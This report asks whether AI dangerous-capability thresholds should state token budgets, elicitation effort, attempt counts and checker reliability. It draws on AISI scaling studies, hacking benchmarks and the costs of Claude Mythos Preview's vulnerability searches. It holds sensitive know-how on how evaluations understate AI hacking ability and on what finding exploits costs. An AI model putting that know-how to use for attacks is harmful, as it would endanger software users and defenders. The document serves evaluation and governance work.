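# Should dangerous-capability thresholds state a compute budget, elicitation effort and number of AI instances?

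## What a capability threshold leaves unstated

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that calls for specified safeguards once a model reaches it. AI developers include such thresholds in their published safety policies, and a California law and a European Union code of practice now contain provisions about them. A model crosses a typical threshold when it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Other thresholds concern cyberattacks or the automation of AI research.

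The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, covers thresholds based on compute and risk as well as ability. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms let a smaller training run produce a dangerous model. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and severity of harm, the way aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures per flight hour, but nobody has the historical data to make such estimates well for AI. Ability thresholds are a compromise and have become the usual choice, because ability is more closely tied to harm than training compute is and easier to measure than risk. The brief leaves open how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

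Whether a model is judged to have reached a capability threshold affects which precautions its developer takes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. As a model approaches one, the policies call for stronger protection against theft of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and for safeguards against misuse once the model is in service. Eight policies also give conditions under which the company would halt development. A judgment that the model has not reached a threshold triggers none of these measures. The developer usually makes this judgment about its own model, and if it then publishes the weights for anyone to download, it often cannot take the release back.

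### How testers reach a verdict

To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do in a field such as virology or hacking, and then judge what the results mean. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common designs. In a relative assessment, testers compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer considers safe. In a bottleneck assessment, experts pick a skill that novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, novices carry out a harmless stand-in for a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how well the two groups do.

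Developers mostly judge a model safe on such tests because it fails at something. If a novice using the model still performs far below an expert, the developer concludes that the bottleneck remains and the model is under the threshold. How much that failure shows depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. A tester who does little of it will see failures that a determined user would get past. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

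The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers match the elicitation that the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve with their resources, and Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, see developers moving the same way. Testers can follow this sensible advice only after someone has decided which adversary to consider, with how much money and for how long. Published thresholds often don't specify even the adversary. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), many leave it unclear whether they describe the model's raw ability or its ability when used by a particular kind of user, such as a novice or an expert.

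### What the word "can" assumes

A developer might write that its model cannot carry out some attack. If the statement omits the elicitation conditions, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, calls it "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Several quantities make up that configuration.

One thing a threshold leaves unstated is the budget for each attempt. Inference compute is the computing used to run a model after it has been trained. Testers usually cap it with a token budget, which limits how many tokens, or word pieces, the model may read and write on one attempt. They can cap spending instead. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models worked separately on one task and could spend up to $10,000. A model that hits its cap fails the attempt, and the score alone doesn't show whether it ran out of tokens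 or didn't know how to do the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields. They want evaluators to report capability as a function of inference compute.

Elicitation effort is harder to quantify because much of it is human labour. Some of that labour goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, and its sample text describes a fictional developer that puts six full-time researchers on elicitation for eight weeks. An outside user might spend only an afternoon. But they might also need no time at all, since a good scaffold spreads freely once someone has published how to build it,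 as Goemans and colleagues point out.

Wall-clock time and the number of instances should be considered together. An instance is one running copy of a model, and many can run at once from the same weights. A user with more compute can put it into one long attempt (serial scaling) or many separate attempts (parallel scaling). Some tasks benefit more from a long continuous effort, and others from many fresh starts. Where fresh starts work, running more instances saves time. One instance would need more than two weeks to make a hundred four-hour attempts, while a hundred instances could make them all in four hours.

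Whether a model meets a capability threshold depends on the compute budget, the elicitation effort, the time allowed and the number of instances. It also depends on what counts as success. A threshold can leave any of these unstated.

A capability threshold may leave unstated how often the model must succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) contrasts the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, an optimistic bound on ability, with the chance that all of them do, a pessimistic bound. The optimistic bound is the relevant one for an attacker who can try a hundred times unnoticed, while a company that wants to hand its research over to AI needs a measure closer to the pessimistic bound. METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a chosen success rate. It uses rates of 20%, 50% and 80%,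 so a single model has several time horizons.

A capability threshold also leaves unstated who or what judges whether an attempt has succeeded. The judge may be a program, a specialist who reads the output, or another AI model, and the choice can determine whether the tested model is found to have crossed the threshold.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model tries to break into a test server. It succeeds on 1% of attempts, and each attempt costs $20 of inference compute. The threshold is that the model "can do the task at least half the time". Has the model reached it?

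Write p for the probability that one attempt succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 this gives:

| Attempts | Total spending | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 1% |
| 5 | $100 | 5% |
| 25 | $500 | 22% |
| 69 | $1,380 | 50% |
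| 100 | $2,000 | 63% |
| 300 | $6,000 | 95% |

The model's chance of succeeding at least once is 49.5% with 68 attempts and just over 50% with 69. It therefore misses the threshold with one attempt, which costs $20, and meets it with 69, which cost $1,380, even though the weights, task and wording are the same. A tester who stopped after one attempt and a tester who paid for 69 would reach opposite verdicts without either breaking a rule.

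A related figure is the cost per success, which is total spending on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If one attempt costs c, the expected cost per success is c/p, here $20 / 0.01 = $2,000. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the fact that it takes 1/p independent attempts on average, here 100, to get the first success. The $2,000 exceeds the $1,380 for even odds because an unlucky user may need several hundred attempts, which raises the average. If p is zero, the cost per success is infinite, and this is the only case in which "cannot" holds at every budget.

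In practice, the tester doesn't know that the probability of success is 1%. Five attempts per task is fairly common (McFadyen and colleagues ran five in each condition), and at p = 0.01 a tester who runs five will see no successes 95% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that in this case the usual estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, even though the true probability may be above zero.

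Suppose a more patient tester pays $4,000 for 200 attempts and sees two successes. The 95% confidence interval for p then runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so even odds of a success might take 20 attempts or more than 500. The tester has spent nearly three times what it takes to cross the line, and the model's position relative to it is still unclear.

The choice of estimator also matters. Putting the measured 1% straight into the formula gives a biased estimate, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows by simulation. The standard remedy is to compute the share of all possible sets of k attempts, drawn from the n on record, that contain at least one success. With s successes on record, that share is 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For two successes in 200 attempts and k = 60, the simple method gives 45% and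 the remedy gives 51%, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold even though both come from the same test log.

### Two assumptions that can fail

The arithmetic above assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a success cheaply.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough correction that treats k attempts as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) effective ones, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts. With a ρ of only 0.05, 69 attempts count as about 16, and the chance of success drops from 50% to roughly 15%. A larger budget hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, here 20. The chance of success therefore levels off near 18%, and the model stays under the threshold at any budget. *UpSkill* calls the adjustment crude, so these figures are crude too, but they show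 how much a small correlation can reduce the effect of a large budget.

On real tasks, some failures persist across repeated attempts. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models eight attempts each at chains of twenty coding requests, and every attempt by every model failed on 19 of the chains. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. Copies of a single model would presumably overlap at least as much as these different models did.

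Averages can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model scores 1% over a hundred tasks. It might have a 1% chance on every task, in which case 69 attempts at each would solve about half of them. Or it might always solve one task and never the other 99, in which case 69 attempts at each would still solve only one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) handles this by giving each task its own success probability and averaging the formula over the tasks, which a tester who has only the overall average cannot do.

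The assumption that the user can recognise a success fails for a different reason. After sixty-nine attempts, the user has many candidates, nearly all of them wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from precision, the ability to pick out the right attempt. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. The share of problems for which the best automatic selection method tested picked a right answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the additional 9,900 attempts would barely help a user without the answer key.

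Checking candidates also costs money. If a specialist charges $100 to examine each one in the invented case, each attempt costs $120, an even chance of at least one success costs $8,280, and the expected cost per success is $12,000.

A checker that is easy to run but makes mistakes may be worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that when a checker accepts some wrong answers, accuracy has an upper limit that no compute budget can raise. Suppose the checker in the example accepts every real success and 2% of the failures. Real successes it accepts then make up 1% of all attempts, and failures it accepts make up 1.98%, so only about a third of accepted attempts are real successes. A user who takes the first accepted attempt will be right about a third of the time, however many attempts the budget allows, and so cannot succeed "at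 least half the time". *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a similar persistent gap between automatic and manual checking, and more false positives on harder problems.

The ceiling disappears for a user who can try out each accepted candidate. That is often realistic for a break-in, where the attacker can see whether the attempt worked, but much less so for a pathogen. Testers choose whether to assume such a user, even if they don't notice the choice. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment twice, once telling the model whether each submission was correct and once telling it only that the answer had been saved. The first version amounts to giving the user a perfect, effortless checker.

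### Three places to write the conditions

A developer or regulator can write operating conditions into the threshold itself, into the testing procedure, or only into the published report of results. The choice affects who can change the conditions and whether they bind anyone.

With its conditions stated, the threshold might read "at least half the time, for no more than $2,000 of inference compute." The model in the example meets this threshold, with a 63% chance of success, and a tester who has spent only $20 has not finished the test. The developer would have to amend the policy to change the budget. The drawbacks are that someone must choose and defend the $2,000 figure, and that prices change. If the budget were $1,000, the model would get 50 attempts and miss the threshold, with a 39% chance of success. If the price of an attempt then halved, $1,000 would buy 100 attempts and a 63%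 chance, so the model would cross the threshold without any change to its weights. It is debatable whether this is a flaw, since more people can afford a cheaper attack.

If the conditions are in the testing procedure, the threshold still reads "at least half the time", and a separate protocol tells testers to spend, say, up to $500 per task. The result is 22%, so the verdict is "not reached". The Frontier Model Forum's advice to match the adversary's resources concerns the testing procedure. So does *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which holds that evaluation methods must account for an actor's financial capacity, meaning what the actor could buy as distinct from what it already controls. A procedure can be as precise as a threshold, but the developer can change the $500 without changing the published threshold, and outsiders can't know unless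 it publishes the procedure as well.

The remaining option is to state the conditions only in the report, after the tests. For full credit under the STREAM standard, a report must give each evaluation's resource ceilings, such as the maximum time or tokens, along with the number of runs and the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability. This helps readers, because someone who sees "no successes in five attempts at $20 each" can do the sums above and discount the verdict. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* similarly recommends publishing the result as a lower bound and disclosing the elicitation conditions. But McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that their standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report can satisfy it while describing a badly flawed evaluation. A developer that tested with $100 and disclosed this has complied, even if the attackers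 it worries about could easily spend $2,000.

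## The same models tested at small and large token budgets

In the invented break-in, every attempt had the same 1% chance of success, so anyone could calculate how much a larger budget would raise the overall chance. A real model given more tokens may solve a task it had been failing, or it may keep making the same mistake, so testers have to try several budgets to find out which. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published several experiments of this kind. The broadest is by McFadyen and colleagues at AISI.

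Most published scores come without a budget, so comparing them would not have worked. The team checked 61 sources, such as developers' announcements and leaderboards, that reported scores on the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) it wanted to use. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 no time limit and 57 no spending cap.

### How the study worked

The main experiment tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. It used five benchmarks: TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many disciplines) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The researchers then added existing data from two AISI hacking tests, bringing the total to twelve models and seven benchmarks.

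Each model made five attempts at each task under each set of rules. The budget per attempt ranged from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on the longer hacking test. An agent usually rereads its history at every step, and that reading counts towards the budget, so a budget of 10 million tokens allows far less than 10 million tokens of new work.

A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary the model had written. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but only one of the two versions of the main experiment included feedback on whether each answer was right. An attempt ended if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

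### From a score to a curve

For every attempt, the researchers noted how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. They could then draw a cumulative success curve, which gives the share of attempts that had succeeded by each point:

S(t) = (attempts with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all attempts)

One set of runs at a large token budget therefore also gives the score for every smaller budget. The score can never fall as the budget grows, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. This scoring is generous to the model when nobody tells it which answers are right. When the team counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

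To see whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers measured its slope at the budget cap:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million has a slope of 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. The team called growth weak if the slope was below 1 point, meaning the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. If the score is still rising at the token cap, it is only a lower bound on what the same setup could reach with more tokens.

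### Large gains, small gains and one flat line

The table gives the average gain from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget in the study. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, because some budget increases are much larger than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
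|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain in points on TerminalBench came from raising the budget by a factor of only 1.4, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The gain is much larger from a lower baseline. AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The claim that larger budgets barely help on software therefore holds only for testers who already allow large budgets.

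In this setup, raising the token budget 625-fold had almost no effect on HealthBench scores, and every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. A developer that tested medical knowledge this way could leave the token budget out of its report without misleading readers.

The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain. It comes from a test of only twelve problems, so it amounts to about one and a half problems, and some of the twelve may have been in the newer models' training data. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also have a spread of 10 to 11 points around the average.

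In the runs without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts ran out of tokens. When a model keeps repeating an answer, raising the token cap alone will do little, though a different scaffold might help.

Letting the model resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback on whether it was right, and by 9.3 points without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without), and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

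The study's scores are lower bounds in the sense that a determined team could probably get more out of these models, since the techniques were deliberately simple and every model used the same general scaffold. However, the runs with feedback in effect supplied a perfect checker. A programmer with good automatic tests has something close to one, but someone asking an obscure chemistry question usually doesn't, so the scores with feedback may overstate what the models can do for that person.

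### Newer models get more from a large budget

On most of the benchmarks, newer models scored higher at the cap and often began to succeed with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether newer models gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens, using a rank correlation between release date and slope. A value of 1 means that every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.94 on AISI's short hacking tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. These figures are rough because most benchmarks had only six models. The hacking result is the most reliable, since it covers ten.

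The improvement comes mostly from newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Reductions in tokens per solved task were less even. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

A small token budget can mislead developers who compare a new model with an older one they consider safe. If only the new model would do better with a large budget, testing both on a small one will make them look more alike than they are. The error grows with each generation if the developer keeps the old cap so that results stay comparable.

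Some comparisons between models give the same result at small and large budgets, though. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested models on short hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and then with 50 million. At both budgets, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Comparisons between models of similar strength may well hold when the budget changes, but a verdict that depends on an absolute score is more likely to change.

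### One long attempt or ten short ones

In the results so far, the extra tokens allowed longer attempts. McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed their runs to compare ways of dividing a fixed total of tokens among attempts. With a total of 10 million tokens, for example, a model gets either one attempt of 10 million or ten attempts of 1 million each, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

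| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total at which ten short attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

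The scores are averages over the six models at each benchmark's cap. Ten short attempts did best on every benchmark, but on the three where the model works with tools, their lead was narrow and appeared only near the cap. A model that has to explore a codebase before changing anything uses tokens on that exploration, so if the tester splits the budget too thinly, all ten attempts end before they make real progress. Questions from Humanity's Last Exam don't require this initial exploration.

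On Humanity's Last Exam, one way of spending 5 million tokens gives a score above 50% and the other gives a score below it. If a threshold were set at 50% and specified only the total token budget, it would be unclear whether the model had crossed it.

The benchmarks with the largest gains from short attempts are also the ones where an outside user would find it hardest to pick the right answer out of ten. The researchers checked that lenient marking did not explain the gain. Another AI model had graded Humanity's Last Exam, and when two stronger models regraded a sample, they found one wrongly accepted answer among 2,186 incorrect ones. The regrading settles whether a right answer was among the ten, but it doesn't help a user without a grader pick it out.

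Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse with split attempts on TerminalBench. However, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, an agent's solutions improved quickly at first as it used more tokens, but the gains faded until a single long run fell behind independent attempts. Human contestants, by contrast, kept improving at an increasing rate. The two results can both be true, since newer models may be able to continue a single attempt for longer before separate attempts become more effective. A tester who doesn't know where that point lies has to try both one long attempt and several short ones.

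### Hacking tasks and The Last Ones

The evidence for large budgets is strongest in hacking, a field where developers also set thresholds. AISI's shorter test has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. All ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes earlier work with Irregular, a company that also runs hacking evaluations. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the last. Older models gained less from larger budgets.

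An attempt still cost only about $10 on average, and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which is not much for a company deciding whether to release one. The objection that large budgets make testing unaffordable is stronger for tests with many more tasks or attempts per task, or with much longer runs.

A small budget can even make an attack look more expensive than it is. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success at different token caps. The cost was high at low caps because almost every attempt used up money without finishing. It fell as the cap rose, then climbed again once the extra tokens went mostly into attempts that had already gone wrong. A tester who sets the cap below the point where cost per success is lowest will overestimate what an attacker must pay.

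The longer test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a cap of 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model AISI tested, including those that succeeded with more tokens.

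Some models finish the task when given 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. By August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had finished once in ten attempts in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and its attempts are independent, it has about an even chance of finishing at least once in seven attempts. But one success in ten is weak evidence, consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

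More tokens do not help every model. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the weakest and strongest of five models both levelled off before 100 million tokens, the weakest because it could get no further and the strongest because it had little left to do. AISI notes that such curves can't show whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

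The simulation probably also overstates how well long attempts would work on a defended network. Nobody defends the simulated network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it can keep making mistakes for 90 million tokens without risk. On a defended network, each additional hour of activity would give someone another chance to notice.

The price of a given token budget also varies widely between models. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the others on equal tokens, but a user could run it about seventy times for the price of one Opus run.

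### Time horizons depend on the budget

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, varies with the token budget as well as the chosen success rate. AISI calculates its own version for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. It found that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

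The reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks, the smallest number of tokens with which any model succeeded rose with the time a skilled human would take. A task twice as long needed 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine the horizon. But tokens can't be the only obstacle. If they were, a budget twenty times as large should have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold, but the horizon grew six- or sevenfold.

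The July estimate of 14 hours is uncertain because it comes from a fitted curve that runs past the end of the data. The longest task in the set takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. In May, AISI had written that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens its models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The severalfold growth in the horizon is much better supported than the exact number of hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which found a similar effect using its own tasks and a success rate of 50%. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

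The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be progressing. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that doubles every four months on the small budget would double every two and a half months on the large one. A developer that uses such a trend to estimate when its next model will reach a threshold could be wrong by several months.

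AISI's low token cap kept the horizon measurable and let it compare new models with old ones. Those are sound reasons for a low cap when tracking a trend, but not when deciding whether a model is dangerous now. A developer that uses the published horizon to make that decision is relying on a result measured under the low cap.

### One model, one pass mark, two verdicts

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash, another model from the maker of V4-Pro, on a public set of hacking challenges called Cybench. The model solved 86.4% of them with a budget of $2.10. When the researchers replayed the same records and counted only what the model had achieved by the time it had spent $0.80, the score fell to 76.1%.

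Suppose a company had decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it solves 80% of these challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash is above that threshold at a budget of $2.10 and below it at $0.80. Both scores come from the same runs, with the same model, prompts and scaffold. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, it crosses 80% at about $1.15.

The token budget changes the verdict only when the pass mark lies between the scores at the two budgets. Here those scores are about 10 points apart, and a pass mark of 70% or 90% would have given the same verdict at both budgets. On HealthBench the scores differ by a third of a point, so a company could pick almost any pass mark without the budget affecting the verdict. Nobody knows how large the difference will be for a new model before testing it.

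The 80% mark is invented. Real thresholds describe help with an actual attack. However many practice challenges a model solves, evaluators still need an argument about defenders, targets and what the attacker could have done anyway to show that it has crossed such a threshold. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million and so cross a threshold. The experiments do show that the scores used in such an argument can change by ten points or more with the token budget.

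Even with a large token budget, a test can understate a model's ability if the model refuses the tasks. On the same Cybench challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused 90.6% of the attempts, so its score is not evidence that it is bad at hacking. For this reason, UK AISI and CAISI tested American models with their safeguards switched off when comparing them with Kimi K3.

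## What one software vulnerability costs to find: Claude Mythos Preview

Someone searching real software for unknown flaws pays for every attempt, including those on code that has none, whereas a practice challenge is known to have a solution. In April 2026, Anthropic reported what such searches cost when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

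Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious flaw the model found had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost up to $20,000.

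### Five prices for one search

Each run began with a short request to find a vulnerability and then continued without human intervention. The researchers pointed each run at a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Besides the main flaw, the search produced "several dozen more findings". The researchers don't state how severe these were or exactly how many there were, so the table uses an assumed range of 36 to 60.

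| What the price covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| An average run | $20 |
| The run that found the main flaw | $50 |
| One finding of any severity | $330–$540 |
| An even chance of finding the main flaw | about $14,000 |
| The main flaw, counting every run | $20,000 |

These are all upper limits, because Anthropic gives its totals as "under" a round number. The even-chance figure is for 693 runs, which is how many it takes to have an even chance of finding the main flaw, assuming each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

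Carlini and colleagues say the $50 price "only makes sense with full hindsight". Before the search, nobody could know which of the 1,000 runs would succeed, so anyone who wanted the result had to be ready to pay for all of them. The $50 price would apply only to someone who already knew which file to open. Narrowing the search lowers the budget in proportion, so if the model's ranking reliably put the right file among the first hundred, $2,000 would be enough.

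A second search, of the video-processing library FFmpeg, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It found a 16-year-old flaw, which the researchers do not consider critical, and several others they call important. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the others by the time Anthropic published. Counting only those three, the search cost about $3,300 per flaw.

When most attempts succeed, the full cost per success is not much higher than the cost of a successful run. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Mythos Preview built working attacks for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws that were already public, at under $2,000 each. Even if the three failures cost $2,000 apiece, the cost per success would rise only to about $2,300. Counting only successful runs understates the cost of finding unknown flaws far more than the cost of attacking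 known ones.

### What $100, $10,000 and $1 million would buy

A run costs $20, the same as an attempt in the invented break-in, but its chance of finding the main flaw is ten times lower. The next table uses the OpenBSD averages to estimate what different budgets would buy.

| Budget | Runs | Chance of a flaw as serious as the main one | Expected findings of any severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.2–0.3 |
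| $10,000 | 500 | 39% | 19–31 |
| $1 million | 50,000 | nearly 100% | 1,850–3,050 |

The last row assumes the money is spent searching 50 projects like OpenBSD, since a single project would run out of flaws. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low-budget results are informative about misuse by people with few resources, and high-budget results about what well-resourced actors could achieve. Someone with $100 would probably find nothing, although spending it on the five most promising files would work a little better than the table suggests.

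The middle column is very uncertain because one success in a thousand runs is consistent with a true rate from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. The chance of success with $10,000 is therefore between 1% and 94%. Anthropic also picked OpenBSD as one of its most interesting cases after seeing the results, so the average project may well yield less.

At first, Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers. The table therefore shows what the compute would have bought for someone with access to the model, which the general public did not have in April.

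### Human checking

None of these prices includes the cost of having people check the findings. Anthropic hired outside security specialists to do this before it reported flaws to the software's maintainers. In the first 198 reports, the specialists agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, covers a larger sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical.

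Human review soon fell behind the models' output. Anthropic reports that by 2 November its Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that a candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has sorted it, so 37,966 is not a count of vulnerabilities. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can disclose flaws.

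Anthropic doesn't give a price for checking the findings. As a rough guess, if a specialist needs a day per finding and charges $1,000 a day, checking would cost two to three times as much as the search did. At that pace, one specialist would need eight to thirteen years to check the findings from the $1 million search.

An attacker can skip most of this. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches concentrated on memory errors, which a standard tool detects automatically, and Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg. That tool is close to the perfect checker in the earlier examples. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender wants to understand and fix every flaw, so the same search can cost the attacker less per useful result. This advantage is smaller for logic flaws, where a program breaks its own rules without crashing, because no such tool exists for them.

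### Disputes over what counts as a finding

The cost per success also depends on who counts the successes. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger. He found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers of the affected software rated only 51.3% that high. Eighteen of the flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's true-positive rate, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones.

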